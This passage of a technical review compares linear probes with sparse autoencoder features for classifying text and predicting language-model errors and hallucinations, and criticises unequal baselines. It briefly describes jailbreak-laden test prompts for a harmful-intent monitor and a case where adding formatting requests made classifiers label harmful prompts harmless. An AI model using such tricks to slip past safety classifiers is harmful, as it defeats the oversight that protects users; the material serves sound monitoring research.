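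A margin on the overall AUC can also allow a larger difference on some pairs than it appears to. If both predictors rank the "keys" prompts equally well, their whole difference comes from the 31% of pairs in which neither prompt contains the word, so a difference of 0.02 in the overall AUC means a difference of about 0.065 on those pairs. A researcher who cares about the less obvious failures should set a separate margin for them, and would need many more than 19 such failures.

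## Evidence from large comparisons on general classification tasks

The largest comparisons of linear probes and SAE features mostly test how well each predicts properties of a text, such as its topic, its grammar or whether its author wants help with something harmful. Only two of the studies below test predictions of the model's own mistakes, so the AUCs are a poor guide to how well either method would predict errors. The comparisons still offer relevant evidence on how both kinds of classifier perform with few labels, wrong labels or unfamiliar text, and on how much an unequal comparison can distort the results.

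These tasks should also suit sparse features better than error prediction does. A model is more likely to have a feature for Python code or living rooms than one for its own mistakes. If small feature sets rarely beat a probe on these tasks, we have less reason to expect them to beat one at predicting errors.

### An early result on biology prompts

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, published in October 2024 by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early comparison of raw activations and SAE features. The researchers trained logistic regressions on each to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. For both, they tried the values at the last token and the maximum of each value over the prompt. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included more synthetic prompts and one set labelled "human". The researchers asked readers to treat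 the results as preliminary.

When the classifier used each feature's maximum activation across the prompt, the features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On the "human" set, raw activations from the last token did best. The pattern was similar in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3 Sonnet, for which the SAE had a million features. This may be because taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which could let it fit quirks of the synthetic data. The researchers had also added extra biology text to the SAE's training data, which gave the features an advantage.

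The features had the clearest advantage over the raw activations on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The features reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw activations.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the SAE's reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as one trained on the features or the raw activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty shrinks every activation value, which leaves some of each feature's signal in the error. Finding a signal in the reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the features lack it.

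### One selection rule for 113 datasets

A single task cannot show whether a method's advantage holds on other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes/no labels. The tasks included deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether a tweet expresses happiness. The texts ranged from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set had 1,945 examples.

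Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, and all the classifiers read the last token at layer 20. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, and trained classifiers on the top 16 and the top 128 features of each. They also trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network.

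To avoid rewarding whichever side had more attempts, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who picks the method with the highest validation AUC, and they counted only that method's test AUC. The value of SAEs is then

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice from baselines and SAEs}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice from baselines only}).$$

$\Delta$ is zero if the practitioner chooses a baseline both times. It is negative if an SAE classifier does best on the validation data but worse than the rejected baseline on the test data.

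With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE classifier had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets. When the method for each dataset was chosen by validation AUC, including SAE classifiers among the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this selection rule can disadvantage SAEs, since every extra SAE classifier is another chance for a lucky validation score. But the SAE classifiers also had lower test AUCs than the baselines when the researchers compared them directly. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same overall result, though SAEs did clearly better on a few datasets.

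Using layer 20 throughout may also have hurt the classifiers trained on small feature sets. When no single feature at a layer matches the property, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related directions, while a classifier on 16 features has fewer to combine.

The dictionary size of an SAE hardly affected how well its classifiers performed. SAEs with more active features per token gave better classifiers, although sparsity is what makes the features readable. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

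### Few labels, unequal classes and wrong labels

Since features should help most when the data are poor, Kantamneni and colleagues also made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | Settings | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | 20 sizes from 2 to 1,024 | Choice by validation AUC | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Choice by validation AUC | No meaningful gain |
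| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0% to 50% | Logistic regression against one classifier on 128 features | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with 300 altered test examples each | Logistic regression against one SAE classifier | Often worse than the probe |

The researchers could not use validation scores in the last two cases, because flipped labels make the validation labels wrong too, and under distribution shift the validation data no longer resemble the test data.

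With very few examples, several methods often had a perfect validation AUC, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. The rule therefore usually chose an SAE classifier, but these choices did not improve results on the test set, so they are not evidence in favour of SAEs.

The small-sample result matters most for predicting errors, because wrong answers can be scarce. Across these datasets, tuning a penalty on the probe's weights seems to have controlled overfitting about as well as using a short list of features did.

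### A "living room" feature that misses French

To test distribution shift, Kantamneni and colleagues used two existing datasets with unusually difficult examples and altered six others. They translated three of these and changed the names in the other three, for example by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. They had expected SAE features to transfer well, since a feature for a concept should respond to the concept in any form.

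One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on this task in English but only 0.64 in French. The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. The description was accurate for English but too broad, because the feature did not respond to mentions of living rooms in every language.

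Irrelevant features were a smaller part of the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues took the top eight features for each of three tasks and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the altered text by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for another task, far less than the classifiers had lost on that text. The descriptions were also an imperfect guide, since o1 ranked a feature about laboratory equipment last of the eight for "living room", but that feature had the highest AUC on French text, at 0.648.

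This result seems to conflict with the advantage that Bricken and colleagues found on translated prompts. But their classifier could use many features from every token of the prompt, so it could still work if some of those features were active only on English. They also used a different model and a dictionary trained on extra biology text. Together, the results suggest that transfer depends on which features the classifier uses, and that using an SAE does not guarantee it.

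### How unequal pooling can favour features

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why their results were less favourable than those of Bricken and colleagues. One possible reason was pooling, which lets a classifier detect a word anywhere in the text, whereas a probe on the last token depends on the model having copied the relevant information there.

They tested this in three steps, counting how often the SAE classifier had a higher AUC than the baseline:

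1. Both classifiers used only the last token, and the SAE won on 2.2% of the datasets.
2. The SAE classifier used each feature's maximum over all tokens, while the baseline still used only the last token. The SAE's share of wins rose to 19.6%.
3. Both sides could use either the last token or a pooled version, with the choice made on validation data. The SAE's share fell to 8.7%.

The paper's text mentions 60 datasets, but the published results list 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of 46. The changes therefore come from only a few datasets, but they are large enough to show how a study that stopped at the second step could overstate the value of SAEs.

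Because taking the maximum works poorly for raw activations, the researchers trained an attention-pooled probe for the third step. If $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, its score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}.$$

The vector $v$ gives each token a score, as an ordinary probe's weights do. The vector $q$ determines each token's weight $\alpha_t$, and these weights always add up to 1. Training adjusts both vectors, so the probe has about twice as many parameters as an ordinary one.

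Suppose a prompt has three tokens and only the middle one is relevant. The values of $x_t\cdot v$ are 0.2, 2.0 and −0.1, and those of $x_t\cdot q$ are 0, 3 and 0. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the score is about 1.82. A probe on the last token would give −0.1, and a plain average over the tokens would give 0.7.

The table shows test AUCs for four of the datasets. The SAE values are the highest among the six versions tested, which favors the SAE in the comparison.

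| Task | Probe on the last token | Best SAE classifier | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a place in New York in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is a post hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Is an action morally acceptable? | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.860 |
| Is a medical text about digestive diseases? | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

On the first two tasks, the SAE appears useful only when the comparison leaves out the attention-pooled probe. On the last task, it outperforms that probe too. For error prediction, a classifier on pooled features therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that can also use every token.

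### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar study in March 2025. They focused on one practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20.

The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added "jailbreaks" (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests. They also made some requests harmless while leaving the alarming words in place, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 examples in the shifted test set came from other sources and used jailbreaks and rewordings that did not appear in training.

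The linear probe transferred better than the SAE features, although they, like Kantamneni and colleagues, had expected the opposite. The probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on shifted ones. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. A classifier using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on shifted ones.

Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the probe. The probe scored so high that SAE features could at best have matched it. The study is therefore good evidence that the probe was sufficient for this task, but weaker evidence about tasks that are difficult for probes.

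To see whether the SAE had lost relevant information, Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations. Using the reconstruction lowered AUC by at most 0.0024 on familiar prompts, but on shifted prompts it lowered AUC by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the one trained further on chat. With the original SAE, the probe on the reconstruction ranked about one pair of shifted prompts in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the full activations.

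Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the features' weaker transfer:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even within the model. It may depend partly on the values of the people who labelled the examples. In that case a perfect SAE would have the same problem.
- The model may use a few clear concepts that the SAE has learned only in a distorted form.
- Some of the directions that matter may be missing from the dictionary, so the classifier has to approximate them with other features.
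- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the relevant concepts, so choosing a few features does not favour the relevant ones.

The researchers suspect a mixture of these explanations. The test on reconstructions gives some support to missing directions, because a probe on the reconstruction can use every feature, so a short feature list cannot explain why it performs worse. The first explanation, a vague concept, fits less well with the dense probe's success, since any linear classifier should find a vague concept hard to apply to new prompts. Accidental patterns probably mattered less than they otherwise would have, because the researchers had already removed the ones they found.

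Better SAEs could correct distorted or missing concepts, but they would not help if the property being detected has no short description in terms of the model's concepts. This limit also applies to predicting errors, which may have even less in common with one another than harmful requests do. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of SAE research, though they still expect SAEs to be useful in some situations.

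### Favourable results and their baselines

Several studies from 2025 found that classifiers using sparse features outperformed linear probes. In most of them, the feature classifier had access to more of the text than the probe did.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested Gemma 2 models on tasks such as recognising jailbreaks and toxic messages. They summed each feature's activation over all tokens, then set the feature's value to 1 if the sum was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on all of these binary values generally beat a probe on the raw activations. On toxic messages in several languages, its F1 score was 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for the probe.

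The probe read only the last token, so this comparison resembles the second step in Kantamneni and colleagues' pooling experiment. Adding up activations may also reveal a text's length, because a feature that averages 0.05 per token passes the threshold only in a text of more than 20 tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold to their pooled features, the results got worse.

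Gallifant and colleagues also tested whether SAE features could predict a model's own errors. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B answered factual questions, and another model marked the answers right or wrong. Classifiers on SAE features predicted the marks from the question and any accompanying text. F1 was above 0.80 when the accompanying text was correct, and about 20% lower when the researchers removed or altered it. The features generally did better than the last-token probe here too.

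Features from the much smaller Gemma 2 2B predicted the larger model's errors about as well as the larger model's own features did. Gallifant and colleagues see this as a promising sign that small models could oversee large ones. It also suggests that much of the signal is about the question and its accompanying text, not the larger model's own knowledge.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI studied GPT-4o with an SAE of about half a million features. They classified harassment, violence and the sentiment of film reviews. They also predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, were correct. For this task they sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. No question appeared in both the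 training and test sets.

A classifier that used the maximum value of each of 1,000 selected features across tokens beat a last-token probe on harassment, violence and the SimpleQA answers. It did worse than the probe on sentiment when there were few training examples. Using the features' values at the last token instead improved the sentiment result, so taking the maximum probably hurt performance. The model may already collect a review's sentiment at the last token, in which case the other tokens mostly add noise.

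The advantage also depended on the test data. Tillman and Mossing ran four transfer tests, from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations. The features transferred worse than the last-token probe in two of them. Tillman and Mossing also found that taking the maximum of raw activations made the probe worse, but they did not try an attention-pooled probe.

They did try another way to give a dense probe access to the whole text. They added a question at the end, such as whether the passage contained violence, and read the raw activations at the last token of this longer prompt. To answer the question, the model has to bring the relevant information to that position. This "prompted" probe requires extra computation for every text, but it needed the fewest labels and, with plenty of labels, did about as well as the SAE classifier. It also transferred at least as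 well as the ordinary probe in all four tests. These results support the view that the SAE's advantage over the last-token probe came largely from its access to the other tokens.

In *SAE-FiRE*, Zhang, Liu and Du (2025) tried to predict from the transcript of a company's earnings call whether its next profits would be above or below analysts' forecasts. The transcripts averaged more than 8,000 words. With Gemma 2 2B, a logistic regression on 1,500 sparse features had an AUC of 0.657. On the raw activations, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.628 and a small neural network had 0.634.

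The comparison did not isolate the effect of the SAE, because the SAE features were summed over the whole transcript (up to 20,000 tokens) at a middle layer, while the raw activations came from the final token at the last layer. The end of an earnings call may contain little about next quarter's profits, and other studies generally find that middle layers work better than the last one. If about a quarter of the 1,389 test transcripts came before disappointing results, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.016, so even the lead of 0.023 over the neural network may be partly chance.

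The most convincing favourable result comes from a company's working system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the online retailer Rakuten's AI agents. The filter's classifiers labelled each token using activations from Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with 32,768 features. To protect privacy, the developers trained the classifiers on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

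The SAE classifier beat the classifiers on raw activations, including an attention-pooled one, and its lead was largest on real messages. Pooling cannot explain this result, because the task is to label single tokens and the comparison included the strongest kind of baseline. Rakuten deployed the SAE classifier. A smaller language model that the developers trained specifically for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE classifier, and more items when partial matches counted.

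The choice of classifiers may still account for some of the gap. The SAE classifier was a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, and the main classifier on raw activations was another kind of tree ensemble. Each had performed best on its type of input, but a decision tree usually splits the data on one input at a time. That suits features with separate meanings and does not suit the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. The report gives no result for a small neural network on the raw activations of each token, which would test this explanation.

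Goodfire suggests several reasons its result differs from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. The dictionary was only 8 times as wide as the residual stream, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, and a smaller dictionary may split concepts into fewer narrow features. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support, but the SAE had been trained on Japanese text. The SAE classifier had no advantage on English data alone, which gives this last reason some support.

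### How the results fit together

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies published up to October 2026 and compared the findings of Gallifant and colleagues with those of Kantamneni and colleagues. They warn against explaining the difference simply by saying that one group pooled features and the other did not, since both tested pooled features. The two groups used different baselines, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed within a single experiment that a better baseline removes much of the SAE's advantage.

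Pooling may not explain the whole disagreement, because the two groups also used different datasets, feature selection methods and classifiers. Lamsiyah and colleagues call for an experiment that fixes the model, layer, data, number of labels and amount of tuning, then varies pooling, feature selection and the type of classifier separately. Until someone runs it, we can't tell how much the SAE contributed to the favourable results that used a last-token baseline. Goodfire's result does not have this weakness, but it comes from one task and one SAE.

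Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on the raw activations when researchers can already name and label the property they want to detect. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to reuse one set of features for many questions, or to discover something nobody had thought to label.

### Finding flaws in a dataset

SAEs have produced some of their most practical results when used for discovery. A classifier's most important features can show that it depends on an accidental pattern in the training data. In the biology experiment, Bricken and colleagues noticed that a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit or italic headers, counted strongly towards "harmless". The synthetic harmless prompts contained such instructions more often than the harmful ones.

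They used this discovery to make the classifiers mislabel harmful prompts. They wrote three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, adding a different formatting request to each version. The classifier on features and the one on raw activations both labeled almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless. To look for a similar weakness without the SAE, they examined the raw coordinates with the largest weights and the prompts on which those coordinates were most active. They found polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which had much less effect.

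Single coordinates are a weak baseline for this purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better one, an ordinary linear probe, on a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. When the researchers ran the linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, the highest-scoring tokens were also mostly punctuation marks, so the probe would have revealed the same flaw in the dataset.

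Something similar happened with CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature was active on ungrammatical text, including sentences, such as "He will can go", that CoLA labels as grammatical. A linear probe trained on the same labels also picked out mislabelled sentences. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with 13%, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

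The single feature, a classifier on 128 features and the linear probe had about the same accuracy over the whole test set. On the sentences whose labels the language models rejected, the single feature agreed with the models most often and the linear probe least often. A likely reason is that a classifier with one input has little capacity to learn the mistakes in its training labels. Error labels can also contain mistakes, so a feature that disagrees with them may be worth checking before discarding it.

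Smith and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in their own data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at detecting harmful intent, because only the harmless examples included questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before the main comparison, so their linear probe also benefited from the SAE and might have transferred less well without it. They doubt they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone, except by reading through the data, but they accept that Kantamneni and colleagues' method might have found it.

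Features still have some advantages. A probe gives each token only one score, so a strong cue can hide a weaker one, while a list of features can show several cues separately. Public catalogues already contain descriptions and example texts for many features, which saves the work of running a probe over millions of tokens. Smith and colleagues also point out that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model under study, because the flaw is in the data. A researcher can look for the flaw with a small open model and then train the final classifier on a larger one.

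In the GPT-2 small experiment, running the linear probe on other text might well have drawn attention to the word "keys" too, since that word accounts for most of the probe's AUC.

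## Evidence from hallucinations and wrong answers

Research on hallucinations is closer to error prediction than most of the large comparisons, because its labels usually mark a model's own mistakes. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the source material does not support. Several studies report that sparse features detect hallucinations better than methods based on raw activations. Such a result favours sparse features only if the dense baseline uses the same layer and tokens, combines the tokens at least as well, and gets as much tuning. None of the studies below has a probe on all the raw activations that clearly meets these conditions.

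### Unsupported claims in answers based on documents

Xiong and colleagues built a detector called RAGLens, which looks for claims in a model's answer that the retrieved documents do not support. They tested it mainly on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses that people had checked for such claims. For Llama2-7B, RAGLens encodes the layer 15 activations at every token of the answer with an SAE of 131,072 features. It takes each feature's maximum over the answer and keeps the 1,000 features with the highest mutual information with the label. It then fits an additive model,

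$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(\bar z_j),$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of an unsupported claim, $\bar z_j$ is feature $j$'s maximum, and $f_j$ is a curve fitted to that feature. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

On Llama2-7B's own responses, RAGLens reached an AUC of 0.84, and the best competing method reached 0.75. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on raw activations, reached 0.71, but the paper does not state which layer or tokens SAPLMA used or how much it was tuned. SAPLMA's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was only 0.52. A classifier with an AUC of 0.71 can typically reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 with a well-chosen threshold, so this baseline could probably have performed better. On Llama2-13B, RAGLens reached an AUC of 0.90, but P(True), a method of asking the model whether its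 own answer is true, reached 0.85.

Xiong and colleagues also varied the parts of their method on RAGTruth's three tasks. The table gives AUCs for Llama2-7B.

| Feature values | Features used | Classifier | Summaries | Questions | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Selected | Additive model | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Maximum over tokens | All | Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
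| Maximum over tokens | Selected | Logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| Maximum over tokens | Selected | Additive model | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

Using the maximum across tokens instead of the last token added 0.016 to 0.073, and using the additive model instead of logistic regression added 0.036 to 0.053. A dense baseline could have used equivalents of both, such as attention pooling and a small neural network. Part of RAGLens's lead may therefore come from unequal pooling, which also favoured features in the general classification tasks.

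The features worked better before the SAE made them sparse. For Llama3.2-1B, Xiong and colleagues compared each feature's value before and after the encoder's activation function, which keeps only the 32 largest values at each token. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.781 before the function to 0.761 after it on RAGTruth. On two sets of labelled summaries, it fell from 0.731 to 0.694 (AggreFact) and from 0.687 to 0.564 (TofuEval). Before the activation function, a feature is a weighted sum of raw activations plus a constant, like a linear probe's score. The SAE may still have helped by supplying many useful directions to pool over.

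A well-tuned dense probe might have matched RAGLens. In a test that seems to include responses from every model in RAGTruth, RAGLens scored 0.88 with Llama2-7B and 0.87 with Llama2-13B. Rathmayr and colleagues' tuned linear probes, which used plain averages of raw activations, did about as well on what appears to be the same benchmark. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is not controlled, but it provides no evidence that the task requires sparse features.

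RAGLens also transferred unevenly. With Llama2-7B, a detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.80 on AggreFact, but one trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute this difference to variety in the training data, since RAGTruth covers three tasks and AggreFact only one. A detector trained on descriptions of data scored 0.54 on summaries. The researchers did not run the same transfer tests on a dense probe.

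### Why a few raw coordinates are a weak rival

In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with Llama2-7B's raw hidden states and kept the same selection rule and additive model. With many inputs (large $k$), the raw states did about as well as the SAE features. As $k$ fell, the raw states lost accuracy faster, especially on AggreFact and TofuEval. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the SAE concentrates the signal in a few dimensions.

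That conclusion matters for readability, but the test does not show that features predict better than a linear probe, because a probe uses every coordinate. Suppose that errors shift the activation vector by $D$ standard deviations in some direction, that the shift is spread evenly over $d$ coordinates, and that the noise in each coordinate is independent. Keeping only $k$ coordinates leaves a shift of

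$$D_k = D\sqrt{k/d}, \qquad \text{AUC}_k = \Phi\big(D_k/\sqrt{2}\big).$$

Llama2-7B has 4,096 coordinates. If $D = 2$ and the signal is spread evenly across them, a probe on all of them has an AUC of 0.92. The AUC falls to 0.76 with 1,024 coordinates and to 0.54 with 16. The actual loss would be smaller, because real signals are less evenly spread and the stronger coordinates could be selected by ranking.

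An SAE feature that responded to exactly this direction would keep the full AUC of 0.92 at $k=1$, as would the linear probe's output, which is also a single number. The signal occupies only one dimension, but the raw coordinates do badly at small $k$ because that dimension does not line up with any of the axes.

Xiong and colleagues also seem to have taken the maximum of each raw coordinate over the answer, a method that other researchers found to work poorly. A stronger test would compare their 1,000 features with a tuned, attention-pooled probe on all 4,096 coordinates.

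### Speech recognition on audio without speech

The most closely matched comparison comes from a study of speech recognition. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes turns background noise into fluent sentences. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these hallucinations from the activations of Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the sound before another part writes the text.

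They used 61,896 clips for training and 26,963 for testing, nearly all without speech. At every layer, they trained one logistic regression on the raw activations and another on the full set of SAE features, with the same scaling and cross-validation. The table gives AUCs on the full test set, averaged over layers.

| Model | Raw values | SAE features | AUC, raw activations | AUC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
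| Whisper small | 768 | 6,144 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1,280 | 10,240 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The features' lead on the larger model, large-v3, is uncertain because the published results may contain a copying error. Two raw-activation classifiers have identical scores on all five test sets, although one was trained on all the data and the other on just one of the three datasets. The last few layers performed best for both kinds of input, which the averages don't show.

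Aparin and colleagues also pooled the two differently. They averaged the raw activations over the whole clip, but averaged each feature only over the moments when it was active. A feature with an average strength of 4 when active therefore gets the value 4 whether it is active for 1% of the clip or 80%. This preserves the strength of brief signals but loses information about how long they lasted.

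The AUC stopped improving after the 50 to 100 highest-weighted features. These features therefore do about as well as the whole dictionary, and roughly as well as the raw activations. This resembles the result for GPT-2 small, where 100 features matched the probe.

The labels limit what the study can show about errors. Aparin and colleagues counted a clip as a hallucination if Whisper's probability of "no speech" was below 0.6 or the average log probability of its text was above −1, without checking the transcripts. Anyone who has these two numbers, which Whisper's software already uses to decide which transcripts to discard, can reproduce every label exactly. The encoder's activations can give an earlier warning, but they cannot add any information about the labels beyond those two numbers.

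### HalluSAE and its dense baselines

*HalluSAE* reports a much larger lead over dense methods. Its detector is an L1-penalised logistic regression on 100 features from layers 23 to 35 of Gemma-2-9B, selected by their estimated effect on the wrong answer's logit relative to the correct one's. After training on part of HaluEval, a set of factual questions, the detector reached an AUC of 0.93 on other questions from that set and 0.80 on TriviaQA, which it had not trained on.

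The results include a logistic probe on raw activations, again called SAPLMA, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.64. But this probe uses only layer 35, while the features come from 13 layers. The paper lists a penalty setting of $C=1$ for the probe, and describes a search over 20 penalty settings for the features. Cross-validation may also have chosen $C=1$ for the probe, but that is the usual default, and it worked badly for Rathmayr and colleagues' probes.

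HaloScope, the strongest dense competitor, used several layers. It scored 0.84 on HaluEval and 0.79 on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA it trailed the sparse features by 0.015, and the standard error of that difference could be as large as 0.010. The version tested was a neural network with 21,504 inputs and about 11 million weights in its first layer, trained on only 1,260 answers. A penalised logistic regression on the raw activations of layers 23 to 35 would be the natural comparison for the sparse features, but the paper does not include one.

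| Study and dense baseline | Layers | Pooling | Classifier | AUC, features and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, SAPLMA | Not stated for baseline | Not stated for baseline | Different | 0.84 and 0.71 |
| Xiong and colleagues, $k$ raw coordinates | Apparently the same | Apparently the same | The same | Equal at large $k$, features ahead at small $k$ |
| Aparin and colleagues, Whisper small | The same | Different averages | The same | 0.74 and 0.76 |
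| Aparin and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 | The same | Different averages | The same | 0.80 and 0.77 |
| *HalluSAE*, SAPLMA | 13 against 1 | Not stated | Logistic regression with different penalties | 0.93 and 0.79 |
| *HalluSAE*, HaloScope | 13 against 6 | Not stated | Logistic regression against neural network | 0.93 and 0.84 |

The researchers' choice of layers may also have raised the features' score. They picked layers where the SAE activations of wrong and right answers diverged, and appear to have used all 1,800 HaluEval answers to do so, including those in the test set. The effect was probably small, because features from all 42 layers scored 0.91.

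The paper is less clear about how much selecting features helps. On HaluEval, 100 random features from the same layers scored 0.76 in one table, and 130 random features scored 0.71 in another. On TriviaQA, the paper reports three scores for random features, ranging from 0.62 to 0.68. All of these are well below the selected features' scores, but they differ more than results from such similar experiments should.

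### An audit with random features

Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and found that selecting features added very little. They used eight multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as common sense, science and medicine. For each combination of dataset, model and dictionary size, they selected 100 features from two layers at the last token of the prompt. The mean test AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.761 for 100 features chosen at random from those active at that token in the same layers.

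The gap of 0.014 is far smaller than the gaps in the original paper, which were at least 0.17 on HaluEval and 0.12 on TriviaQA. The audit used smaller models, other datasets and fixed layers, so it does not directly contradict the original result. But it shows that 100 selected features can give a good AUC even when selecting them adds almost nothing.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate wrong from right answers, using up to 1,000 features at each of several positions. Features at the last prompt token gave a mean AUC of 0.715, with results ranging from 0.63 for fact-checking claims to 0.87 for HaluEval. The mean was 0.740 for features from the model's written reasoning, 0.662 for features from the answer options, and 0.569 for features from the question's text.

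The same features predicted the entropy of the model's answer better than its margin, explaining 28.5% of the variance in entropy and 11.7% of the variance in the margin on the typical run. Entropy depends only on how spread out the model's output probabilities are, while the margin also depends on which answer is correct. Part of the error signal may therefore be uncertainty that the output probabilities already show.

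The audit's baselines are random features and the adapted HalluSAE. It does not include a linear probe on the raw activations, so it does not show whether SAE features predict these errors better or worse than such a probe would. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* describes logistic regressions on raw activations at the end of each answer option in multiple-choice science questions. It tunes the penalty by cross-validation, keeping all the options of a question in the same fold. Using the same procedure with an error label, at the audit's layers and token positions, would provide the missing baseline and would not be hard to do.

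### Testing features for dependence on format

A feature can predict wrong answers because it responds to a question's layout. For example, if a model often fails when the correct option is D, a feature that detects this placement will predict errors on any subject. Nourbakhsh and colleagues presented each question with several templates and answer orders, then calculated an artifact score for each feature from the changes in its activation.

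Most of the score uses a quantity called eta-squared, the share of a feature's variance that a set of categories explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar A_c - \bar A)^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the feature's activation on prompt $i$, $\bar A$ is its overall mean, and $\bar A_c$ is its mean over the $n_c$ prompts in category $c$. The score combines four measurements:

- Dependence on the correct answer's letter, after subtracting the feature's average for each question and template.
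- Dependence on the template, after subtracting its average for each question and answer order.
- Instability when the answer order changes, which is the share of variance that the question and template do not explain.
- The strongest association with the text, such as its length, its subject category or the words it contains.

Each measurement is converted to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, and a feature's artifact score is the highest of its four percentiles. A feature with percentiles of 0.30, 0.45, 0.85 and 0.20 therefore scores 0.85. Nourbakhsh and colleagues rejected any feature that scored above 0.80.

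Of the 711 features that the adapted HalluSAE classifiers used, 679 (95.5%) exceeded the 0.80 threshold in every setting where the method had selected them. Because the score uses percentiles, many features must exceed the threshold whatever they represent. The share ranges from 20% of the tested features, if the four measurements flag the same ones, to 80%, if they flag entirely different ones. The observed 95.5% is above this range, so the method seems to favour features that depend on format or content.

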